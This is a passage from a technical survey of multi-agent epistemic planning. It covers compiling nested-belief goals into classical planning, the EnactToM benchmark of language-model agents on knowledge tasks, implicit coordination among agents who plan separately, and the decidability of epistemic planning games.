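At its extreme, this method has one variable for every possible world, and an agent's view lists the worlds she has ruled out. It can't list the worlds she still considers possible, because agents who see less would then have larger views, which would violate the first condition on perspective functions. With these variables, perspective functions can represent everything that possible worlds can. But the number of variables is exponential in the number of facts, so a planner saves nothing over storing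 the worlds directly.

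## Can knowledge goals be translated into classical planning?

A planner with perspective functions works out nested knowledge during the search, whenever it has to evaluate a knowledge formula. A compiler instead turns each nested belief, up to a fixed depth, into an ordinary fact before the search begins, and adds effects to the actions to keep these facts correct. The result is a classical planning problem that any planner supporting conditional effects can solve. The search must end because the list of facts is finite.

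### Beliefs without "or"

Muise, Belle and colleagues introduced a compiler of this kind in *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (2015) and extended it in *Efficient multi-agent epistemic planning* (2021). It accepts only epistemic literals, which here put belief operators in front of a single fact or its negation. Each agent has two operators, $B_i$ for "$i$ believes that" and $\hat{B}_i$ for "$i$ considers it possible that". A "not" in front of an operator can always move inwards, so "C does not believe that A believes $h$" becomes

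$$¬B_C B_A h \;↔\; \hat{B}_C \hat{B}_A ¬h.$$

States, preconditions and goals are sets of such literals. A state contains the beliefs of one agent, who can be a participant or an outside observer.

Without "or", the compiler can work out the consequences of each literal separately. With "or", it would also have to combine beliefs, since an agent who believes "$p$ or $q$" and "not $p$" should conclude $q$, which follows from neither belief alone. In a consistent set of epistemic literals, any literal that follows from the set already follows from one of its members. The only remaining inference is that an agent considers possible whatever she believes. From $B_B B_A h$, for example, one can infer $\hat{B}_B B_A h$, $B_B \hat{B}_A h$ and $\hat{B}_B \hat{B}_A h$. The compiler lists all these consequences in advance.

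### How many facts the compiler creates

With $f$ basic facts there are $2f$ literals of depth 0, because each fact can be true or false. Each further level puts one of two operators for one of $n$ agents in front, which multiplies the number by $2n$. Up to depth $d$, the compiler creates

$$2f \sum_{k=0}^{d} (2n)^k$$

facts. For three agents, this gives:

| Depth | Facts in general | With one basic fact | With ten basic facts |
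|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14f$ | 14 | 140 |
| 2 | $86f$ | 86 | 860 |
| 3 | $518f$ | 518 | 5,180 |

Some of these literals are redundant, such as "A believes that A believes $h$". Omitting those in which the same agent's operator appears twice in a row would reduce the count from $86f$ to $62f$ and from $518f$ to $254f$. Observability atoms are fewer still, with ten for one basic fact at depth 2.

The 2021 version of the compiler also reduces the number of facts by letting the modeller declare some of them, such as the layout of a building, to be always known. Whether these facts are true is then common knowledge at all times, so they need no nested copies. In the Corridor problem with three agents and depth 3, the 2015 version created $518 · 5 = 2,590$ facts, because all five basic facts had nested copies. In a slightly changed 2021 version of the problem, only the secret has nested copies,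 and the total is $518 + 40 = 558$.

### Effects that keep beliefs consistent

A modeller writes only the main effects of an action. Suppose agent 1 tells agent 2 a secret $s$, and the modeller writes that this adds $B_2 s$. Agent 2 must then also consider $s$ possible, stop considering $¬s$ possible and stop believing $¬s$. Muise and colleagues generate such further effects with six rules:

1. An action that adds a literal removes its negation.
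2. An action that adds a literal also adds everything that follows from it.
3. An action that removes a literal also removes everything from which it follows.
4. If an effect depends on a condition that may or may not hold, the agent stops believing the opposite of the effect. For example, if someone who may be trustworthy tells her a secret, she can no longer be sure that it is false.
5. If an action adds a literal under some condition, a witness who believes the condition comes to believe the literal.
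6. If an action removes a literal, a witness stops believing it, provided the condition for removing it holds from her point of view.

For rules 5 and 6, the modeller specifies when an agent witnesses each action, such as when the agent is in the same room. The compiler also applies the rules to their own results, so one effect can produce a long chain of others. It discards literals beyond the depth bound.

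### The coin goal as a list of facts

A's goal in the coin example is not a set of epistemic literals, because "knows which side" contains an "or". If the coin lies heads up, the closest direct translation is

$$B_A h \;∧\; B_B B_A h \;∧\; ¬B_C B_A h.$$

The second part is now too strong, because B cannot learn that A believes $h$ without learning that the coin lies heads up. The third part is too weak. If C watches A peek but doesn't know which side is up, C doesn't believe that A believes $h$, so the goal would allow C to watch. To fix this, the third part can require C to falsely believe, as C does at the end of the story, that A still considers both sides possible.

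In the compiled files that *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* prints, *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* uses names such as `Ba_not_at_a_l1` for "a believes that a is not at location 1". In the same style, with `P` for "considers possible", the classical goal is:

```
(:goal (and (Ba_heads)
            (Bb_Ba_heads)
            (Bc_Pa_heads)
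            (Bc_Pa_not_heads)))
```

For the classical planner, these are four unrelated facts. Only the effects of the actions connect them. Suppose it is always known whether the box is open and who is looking at it, and that the witnesses of a peek are those who are looking. With the coin heads up, A's peek then has these effects, among others:

| Condition | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|
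| `heads` | `Ba_heads`, `Pa_heads` | `Ba_not_heads`, `Pa_not_heads` |
| B is looking and `Bb_heads` | `Bb_Ba_heads` and its consequences | the negations of these |
| B is looking and `Pb_heads` | `Pb_Ba_heads`, `Pb_Pa_heads` | `Bb_Pa_not_heads`, `Bb_Ba_not_heads` |

If B doesn't know which side is up, he considers it possible that A believes heads and, by a matching effect for tails, that she believes tails. No fact represents that she must believe one or the other, so B has to peek before A does to reach the goal. If A and C are looking at the start and B is not, the plan has five steps instead of four: A distracts C, signals B and opens the box, then B peeks, and A peeks last.

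The order of the peeks matters only because of the translation. Muise and colleagues give the same example with Alice, Bob and a secret in an envelope. If Bob looks first and then watches Alice look, he believes that she believes the secret. If Alice looks first, he doesn't, even after reading it himself. With possible worlds, he ends up with that belief in either order.

### Planning from another agent's point of view

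A state contains one agent's beliefs, so a planner can also work from another agent's viewpoint. To reason as Sue thinks Bob would, it keeps the literals in Sue's state that begin with "Bob believes" and removes that operator. It treats action effects similarly. Muise and colleagues use this to answer questions such as whether Sue believes that Bob can find a plan.

*Resolving Misconceptions* applies the compiler to agents who are wrong about their own plans. In one of its delivery problems, Alice notices that Bob's plan will fail because he is mistaken about where an object is. She can tell him where it is or move it to where he thinks it is.

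### How the compiled problems performed

In the 2021 Corridor tests, the number of facts grew quickly with depth, and translation took longer than planning. The times are in seconds:

| Agents | Depth | Facts | Translation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 3 | 5,950 | 15.65 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 55.69 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | 1,776 | out of memory |

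With seven agents and depth 5, the compiler itself ran out of memory. Muise and colleagues note that most of the interesting uses they have found need only depth 1 or 2.

Long plans were much less of a problem than deeply nested beliefs. In a rescue problem where four agents search for survivors, share what they find and avoid blocked routes, the planner found a 73-step plan in nine seconds, including translation. The method also benefits from better classical planners. On a Grapevine problem with four agents, eight goals and depth 2, a newer version of the same planner reduced planning time from 216 seconds to 2.35.

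Solving the compiled problem was faster than using EFP 2.0, a planner that searches over possible worlds, in some cases and slower in others. For four agents and four goals of depth 1, the compiled problem took 0.47 seconds and EFP 2.0 took 45 minutes. Removing the facts irrelevant to the goal by hand reduced EFP 2.0's time to 100 seconds. With two goals of depth 2 and the same simplification, EFP 2.0 took 0.91 seconds and the compiled problem took 9.28. Nested beliefs don't add facts to EFP 2.0's states, but longer plans slowed it down considerably.

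### Compiling the initial states instead

In *Beliefs in Multiagent Planning*, Kominis and Geffner (2015) translate knowledge goals without limiting how deeply the knowledge is nested. They use facts about the possible initial states rather than a fact for each nested belief. They assume that all agents initially consider the same states possible and that every action is public. When an agent senses something, the others know what she is sensing but not the result.

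The translation has two kinds of facts. $L/s$ means that the literal $L$ is true now if $s$ was the initial state, and $D_i(s, s')$ means that agent $i$ can tell the initial states $s$ and $s'$ apart. Actions change them as follows:

- A physical action updates the facts $L/s$ separately for each $s$.
- If agent $i$ senses whether $φ$ is true, the action adds $D_i(s, s')$ for every pair of initial states that now give $φ$ different truth values.
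- A public announcement of $φ$ rules out, for everyone, the initial states in which $φ$ is now false.

The planner derives knowledge from these facts using the rule

$$(K_i L)/s \;↔\; L/s \,∧\, \bigwedge_{s'} \big(L/s' \,∨\, D_i(s, s')\big).$$

Agent $i$ knows $L$ if $L$ is true and she can rule out every initial state that would make it false. Since $L$ can itself be a statement about knowledge, the rule applies at any depth of nesting. Each further knowledge operator in the goal adds only one derived fact per initial state. With $S$ initial states, there are $2fS$ facts of the first kind and at most $nS^2$ of the second.

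The difficulty is that $S$ can be as large as $2^f$. In the muddy children puzzle, going from three to seven children increased the number of initial states from 8 to 128 and the number of atoms from 212 to 61,504. One configuration of the Fast Downward planner took 0.02 seconds with three children and 55 seconds with seven.

Agents can keep secrets even when their actions are public, if what an agent senses depends on where she is. In Kominis and Geffner's version of the Corridor problem, $a$ must find out whether $q$ is true and tell $c$ without $b$ learning it. When $a$ speaks, $b$ senses whether the statement "if $b$ is close enough to hear, $a$ knows $q$" is true, and likewise for $¬q$. If $b$ is too far away, both statements are true whatever $a$ knows, so $b$ learns nothing. Kominis and Geffner give a five-step plan in which $a$ learns whether $q$ is true, walks past $b$ to the far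 end of the corridor and speaks there.

### A peek that C can't be sure of

A direct encoding of the coin example has two initial states, heads and tails. When A peeks, the action adds $D_A(heads, tails)$. Everyone, including C, then knows that A knows which side is up, so the goal cannot be reached. These actions are separable, and the goal needs more than two worlds.

The modeller can supply the missing worlds at the start. Kominis and Geffner suggest using extra hidden facts to represent actions with uncertain outcomes, and the same method works here. Let $r$ mean that A's eyes are open when she bends over the box. Nobody knows $r$ at first, so there are four initial states. When she bends over, A senses $r$ and $r ∧ h$, while B and C each sense "if I am looking, $r$ is true". If B is looking, C is not, and $r$ is true, the result is the four-world state that first satisfied A's goal.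 Distracting C and signalling B work as before. The goal must begin with "if $r$", since A can't learn the side with her eyes closed.

C then doesn't know whether A has seen the coin. The false belief from the original story remains out of reach, because in this translation whatever an agent knows is true. The two methods therefore suit different problems:

| What the modeller wants to express | Muise and colleagues | Kominis and Geffner |
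|---|---|---|
| C falsely believes that A has not peeked | yes | no |
| One agent lies to another | yes | no |
| Agents start with unrelated or false beliefs | yes | no |
| B knows that A knows the side, but not which side it is | no | yes |
| An agent knows that the key is in box 1 or box 2 | no | yes |
| Knowledge of any depth | no, only up to the bound | yes |

### Testing language models with compiled goals

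*EnactToM*, published in May 2026, uses compilation to check tasks for teams of language-model agents in a simulated household. One example has the goals that a bowl is on a table, that a cabinet is open, and that agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows where the bowl is. Agent 1 is in the room with the bowl and can send agent 0 two messages. The compiler takes six steps:

1. It creates facts for "agent 1 knows that the bowl is on the table" and "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows this", along with one for agent 0's own knowledge of the bowl.
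2. It adds an "observe" action, which makes agent 1's knowledge fact true if the bowl is on the table.
3. It adds "inform" actions, with which agent 1 tells agent 0 where the bowl is. Each uses up one message token.
4. It adds another kind of "inform" action, with which agent 1 tells agent 0 that she knows where the bowl is.
5. It replaces the nested goal with the new facts.
6. It gives agent 1 two message tokens in the initial state.

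Fast Downward then searches for a plan. Agent 1 can put the bowl on the table, observe it and tell agent 0 that she knows, while another action opens the cabinet. The paper's plan also includes a message about the bowl's position, which the goal does not require.

This compiler is much simpler than the one by Muise and colleagues. None of its described steps deletes a knowledge fact, so agent 1 would still count as knowing that the bowl is on the table after someone took it away. The planner also has access to every agent's private information. A plan therefore shows that the agents could reach the goal if someone who knew everything directed them, but not that they could find the plan themselves.

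The benchmark contains 300 tasks for two to four agents, with goals up to depth 3. Every task bars agents from some rooms and limits their messages, and each agent has private information, such as which cabinet an object belongs in. A coding agent writes the tasks, and two language models judge their quality. Agents also attempt each task with all private information revealed, and the benchmark includes only tasks they can solve. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information.

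In the test itself, success depends only on the physical goals. The knowledge goals become questions at the end, such as what another agent would report about a cabinet. Seven models attempted each task three times. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Standard tasks solved | Standard questions | Hard tasks solved | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
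| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

The last three models did not complete all their runs, and missing runs count as failures. The percentages and error margins are consistent with 40 tasks per set, although the number given in the text is 150.

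None of the seven models solved any hard task in all three attempts, but on average they answered 45% of the questions about those tasks correctly. *EnactToM* interprets this as a gap between reporting what others know and acting on it. The standard tasks do not show the same gap, since four of the seven models scored higher on solving the tasks than on answering the questions, and GPT-5.4 scored the same on both.

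The way the tasks were chosen probably explains part of the difference. The generator learned from examples that models had failed to solve, with a larger share of failures for the hard set. An appendix also describes a filter that keeps only tasks a target model fails with private information. Both steps favour tasks on which models act badly, regardless of what they can answer afterwards. All seven models also did better on questions about hard tasks than on questions about standard tasks, so the hard set's questions may have been easier.

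Reviewers who manually examined 40 failures still found coordination problems in 37 of them. In one task, only agent 0 knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43, but it worked on other jobs for 15 turns without telling anyone. Agent 1 guessed cabinet 40 and sent agent 2 there with the frame. By the time agent 0 passed on the right number, agent 2 had no messages left and the task was about to end.

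## Does the plan need a central planner?

In *EnactToM*, an all-knowing planner checks the tasks, but the agents must plan for themselves. In a setting between these two, a single agent makes the whole plan using only her own limited knowledge. A task can have a plan in one of these settings and none in another.

### Planning from outside and from within

An outside planner knows which world is the actual one. To represent a planner who doesn't, Bolander and Andersen allow an epistemic state to have several designated worlds. A state is global if it has one designated world. It is local for agent $i$ if its designated worlds include every world that $i$ can't tell apart from one of them. When $i$ makes the plan, the designated worlds are the ones $i$ considers possible.

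A formula is true in a state if it holds at every designated world. Actions also have designated events, and an agent can carry out an action if every designated world satisfies the precondition of at least one designated event. After the update, the designated worlds are the pairs of a designated world and a designated event that can occur there. A plan succeeds only if the goal holds at every designated world at the end.

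*Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the two kinds of state lead to different answers. Bob wants to borrow Anne's apartment while she is away. Anne has put the key under the doormat, but Bob doesn't know this. In world $w$ the key is under the mat, and in world $v$ it isn't. The only action is for Bob to try to take the key from under the mat. It has two events: $e$, in which the key is there and he takes it, and $f$, in which there is no key and nothing changes.

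| Planner | Designated worlds before | Designated worlds after | Does Bob have the key in all of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside planner | $w$ | $(w, e)$ | yes |
| Bob | $w$, $v$ | $(w, e)$, $(v, f)$ | no |

The outside planner has a one-step plan, and Bob has none. He will know whether he has the key as soon as he looks, but he can't be sure of success beforehand.

The generals' plan for shared knowledge also works only for an outside planner. General $a$ can't tell whether his messenger got through or was captured, so both events are designated for him, and after a capture no further message can reach $b$.

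In the coin example, A can find her four-step plan from within because she knows who is looking at the box and the plan works whichever side of the coin is up. For a central observer who sees everything, like the control room with all the feeds in Big Brother Logic, planning from within is the same as planning from outside, because the observer considers only one world possible.

### Each agent must know that its action helps

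Anne put the key under the mat, so she knows that $w$ is the actual world and that Bob's attempt will succeed. But Bob has to make the attempt, and he has no reason to expect a key there. Engesser and colleagues therefore count a plan as implicitly coordinated only if each agent, when its turn comes, knows that it can carry out its action and that the rest of the plan will then work. The agents share a goal but don't agree on a plan in advance.

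Each action $a$ has an owner $ω(a)$, the agent who carries it out. Let $((a))φ$ mean that $a$ is possible and $φ$ is true afterwards. An ordinary plan $a_1, …, a_n$ for a goal $γ$ satisfies

$$((a_1))((a_2)) \cdots ((a_n))\,γ,$$

while an implicitly coordinated plan satisfies

$$K_{ω(a_1)}((a_1))\,K_{ω(a_2)}((a_2)) \cdots K_{ω(a_n)}((a_n))\,γ.$$

To check the second formula, a planner shifts its perspective before every action by adding to the current designated worlds all the worlds that the next agent to act can't tell apart from them. If Bob's attempt comes first, the shift from Anne's perspective to Bob's adds $v$, where the attempt fails.

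Now suppose Anne can also phone Bob and tell him where the key is. The new plan starts from her perspective, with $w$ designated. Her announcement removes $v$. The shift to Bob's perspective then adds nothing, because he no longer considers any other world possible, and his attempt succeeds in the only designated world. The plan satisfies

$$K_{Anne}((announce))\,K_{Bob}((take))\,h,$$

where $h$ means that Bob has the key. Anne doesn't have to tell Bob to look under the mat, because he can work that out from the goal and the information she has given him.

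Sometimes sharing the goal is enough. In Bolander's birthday example, the father could phone the post office employee and say only that he wants the present. If the employee adopts this goal, she can see that he needs to know where the present is, and tell him without being asked.

The order of actions can matter for implicit coordination even when it makes no difference to an outside planner. Suppose in the coin example B shares A's goal and has the key to the box. A and C are looking at the box at the start, and B is not. A could distract C, signal B, wait for B to open the box and then peek. This achieves the goal, but B didn't see A distract C, so he thinks C is still looking and will notice the peek. He therefore doesn't know that opening the box will help. If A instead signals B first and distracts C only after B has opened the box, A and B both know at every turn that the rest of the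 plan will work.

### Plans that depend on what agents learn

An agent may not know enough at the start to see that another agent's plan will work. In an example from Engesser and colleagues, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can only pass it to agent 2. Agents 2 and 3 don't know which of them it is for, and only someone who receives the letter can read the name on it. Agent 1 knows that the letter will reach agent 3 if she passes it to agent 2 and he passes it on. Agent 2 can't know this until he has read the name.

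Agent 2 can still plan ahead with a policy, which assigns actions to states instead of listing them in a fixed order. His policy is to keep the letter if it is for him and otherwise pass it on. A policy must be uniform, meaning it assigns an agent the same action in all states she can't tell apart. A central planner only has to cover states that can actually occur, but an implicitly coordinated policy must also cover states that the acting agent wrongly considers possible. Some tasks therefore have a central policy but no implicitly coordinated one.

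Engesser and colleagues' planner took 5 seconds on average to find a plan for delivering a letter among 50 agents. In a harder version, whoever has the letter can only check whether it is for her, so a policy may have to route the letter through every agent. Finding a policy for 30 agents took 39 seconds.

They also tested the planner on the Russian cards problem. Alice and Bob each have three of seven cards, numbered 0 to 6, and Eve has the last one. Alice and Bob want to learn each other's cards through public announcements without revealing to Eve who has any of them. Alice has 0, 1 and 2. The planner required her to announce five possible hands, including her own, and Bob to announce Eve's card afterwards. Alice had 46,376 announcements to choose from, and after about two hours the planner chose this one:

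$$012,\quad 034,\quad 156,\quad 236,\quad 245.$$

Bob has three of the cards 3, 4, 5 and 6. Every false hand contains two of these four, so it contains at least one of his cards and he can rule it out. Eve can rule out only the two hands that contain her single card. Each of Alice's and Bob's cards is in at least one of the three remaining hands and missing from at least one, so Eve can't tell who has it.

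### When agents choose different plans

If all agents follow the same implicitly coordinated policy, they reach the goal. But agents who plan separately may choose different policies. *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) studies when this causes the group to fail.

Suppose either of two agents could reach the goal with a single action. If both are lazy, meaning that they prefer plans in which someone else acts, each waits for the other and they deadlock.

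Eager agents, who prefer plans in which they act themselves, avoid deadlocks but may undo each other's work. In one example, a chess piece stands in the middle of a row of five cells, and the goal is to get it to either end. Agent 1 can only move it left and agent 2 can only move it right. If agent 1 moves it to cell 2, agent 2 may move it back to cell 3, and the two can repeat these moves forever.

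The agents can avoid this by choosing a shortest plan and being eager only when several plans tie for shortest. After agent 1's first move, the piece is one step from the left end and three from the right, so agent 2 lets agent 1 finish. Bolander and colleagues prove that such agents always succeed if they all have the same information and plan for every situation that could arise.

If their information differs, they may disagree about which plan is shortest. Suppose the piece is in cell 3, but agent 1 thinks it could be in cell 3 or 4 and agent 2 thinks it could be in cell 2 or 3. In the worst case, the two plans take this many moves:

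| Plan | According to agent 1 | According to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 moves the piece left | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 2 moves the piece right | 2 | 3 |

Each agent thinks the other's plan is shorter, so neither moves. Bolander and colleagues solve this by measuring a plan's length from the perspective of the agent who has to act. Both plans then take three moves, and since eager agents break ties in favour of their own actions, one agent will start.

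This doesn't help if the agents know about different targets. Suppose both ends are targets, but agent 1 knows only about the left one and agent 2 only about the right one. Each has just one plan that she knows will work, and the two plans conflict. The piece may again go back and forth forever, and no rule for choosing among plans can prevent it, because neither agent has a choice. Bolander and colleagues conclude that every group of two or more such agents can fail on some task that has a solution. (The goal formula they print would require the piece to be at both ends at once. A later version of the example corrects this.)

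Agents can sometimes solve the problem by communicating. In another example, two robots have to pass each other in a narrow space, and each knows only its own destination. They can coordinate if a robot visibly powers down when it arrives, but they then need seven moves instead of the five that would be enough if each knew both destinations.

An agent's choice of action can also convey information. Bolander (2024), in *Implicit coordination for epistemic planning and human-robot collaboration*, describes work in progress on this idea with Victoria Nuñez Romero, using a lever in place of the chess piece. Alice can only pull it left, and Bob only right. If the only target were on the right, pulling left would be pointless. So when Bob sees Alice pull left, he can infer that a target is on the left and let her continue. The method first computes how far each world is from the goal, ignoring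 what the agents know, and then removes possibilities in which the observed action would have made no sense.

Recent work on robots uses similar inferences. In *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), robots that can't communicate directly infer one another's goals from what they observe and choose actions that signal their own. Reasoner and Bezzo (2026) illustrate their planner with three robots searching for a task. The blue robot finds it and goes to fetch the red one, because it expects red to take longer than green to find the task. When green reaches the task, it infers that blue has probably already been there and gone to fetch red, so it waits there.

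### Playing against an opponent

In implicit coordination, all agents work towards the same goal. Maubert and colleagues' reachability games add opponents. In one version, a controller and an environment take turns choosing actions. Both know everything, and the agents only observe. The controller needs a strategy (a rule that gives its next action after every history) that reaches the goal whatever the environment does.

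In another version, the agents themselves are the players, divided into two teams. Each member of the team that wants to reach the goal needs a uniform strategy $σ_a$:

$$\text{if } h \sim_a h', \text{ then } σ_a(h) = σ_a(h').$$

Under a uniform strategy, player $a$ must do the same thing after any two histories she can't tell apart, but she doesn't have to know that the strategy will work. For example, "always look under the mat" is a uniform strategy for Bob and succeeds in the actual world, but it isn't an implicitly coordinated plan, because Bob doesn't know that it will succeed.

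Agents must also know which actions are available to them. *I Would If I Could* (2026), which studies how agents gain and lose actions, points out a side effect of this common assumption. An agent given a new action that is possible only when $φ$ is true also learns whether $φ$ is true. For the other agents, this is much like a semi-private announcement.

The table compares the two games with ordinary planning, where $d$ is the depth of the goal:

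| Who acts | Public announcements | Public actions that may change facts | Conditions about facts only | No restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside planner, no opponent | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| Controller against an environment | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | decidable, in $(d+1)$-EXPTIME | undecidable |
| Team with uniform strategies | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |

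With public actions, dividing the controller's work among a team doesn't make the problem any harder. Everyone sees each action, so all players can tell apart any two different sequences of actions from the same start, and the team can do whatever a controller choosing its actions could do. Maubert and colleagues' algorithm checks a stricter condition, which doesn't change the complexity. After each choice by a team member, her strategy must also succeed from the other worlds she considers possible, so that she knows it will work.

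Distribution costs decidability when actions can be private and all conditions are about facts. Maubert and colleagues prove this with a game in which two players, $a$ and $b$, face an opponent who sees everything. They take turns entering bits into a finite automaton:

1. The opponent enters two bits.
2. Player $a$ learns only the first bit and enters one of her own.
3. Player $b$ learns only the second bit and enters one of his own.

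The team wins if the automaton reaches certain positions at the end of a round. Neither player sees what the other has learned or entered, but their answers have to fit together however long the game lasts. No algorithm can decide in general whether the team has a winning strategy, a result that goes back to work by Gary Peterson and John Reif in 1979. The problem would be decidable if a single controller saw all the bits and chose both answers.

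The problem becomes decidable again if the team's information is hierarchical, meaning that one can order the players so that each can distinguish all the worlds and events that the next one can. The information in the bit game isn't hierarchical, because each player learns a bit that the other doesn't. A team of one is always hierarchical, even if the player has limited information, so the problem is undecidable only if at least two players each see something the other can't.

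Implicit coordination also has a decidable case. *Implicit Coordination Using FOND Planning* allows any initial uncertainty and actions with several possible outcomes, provided that no action increases the agents' uncertainty. Anne's phone call meets this condition, but a secret peek into the box does not, because it leaves C less certain of what A knows. The paper represents a shift of perspective as nondeterminism, so planning methods for actions with uncertain outcomes can account for the other agents' perspectives.
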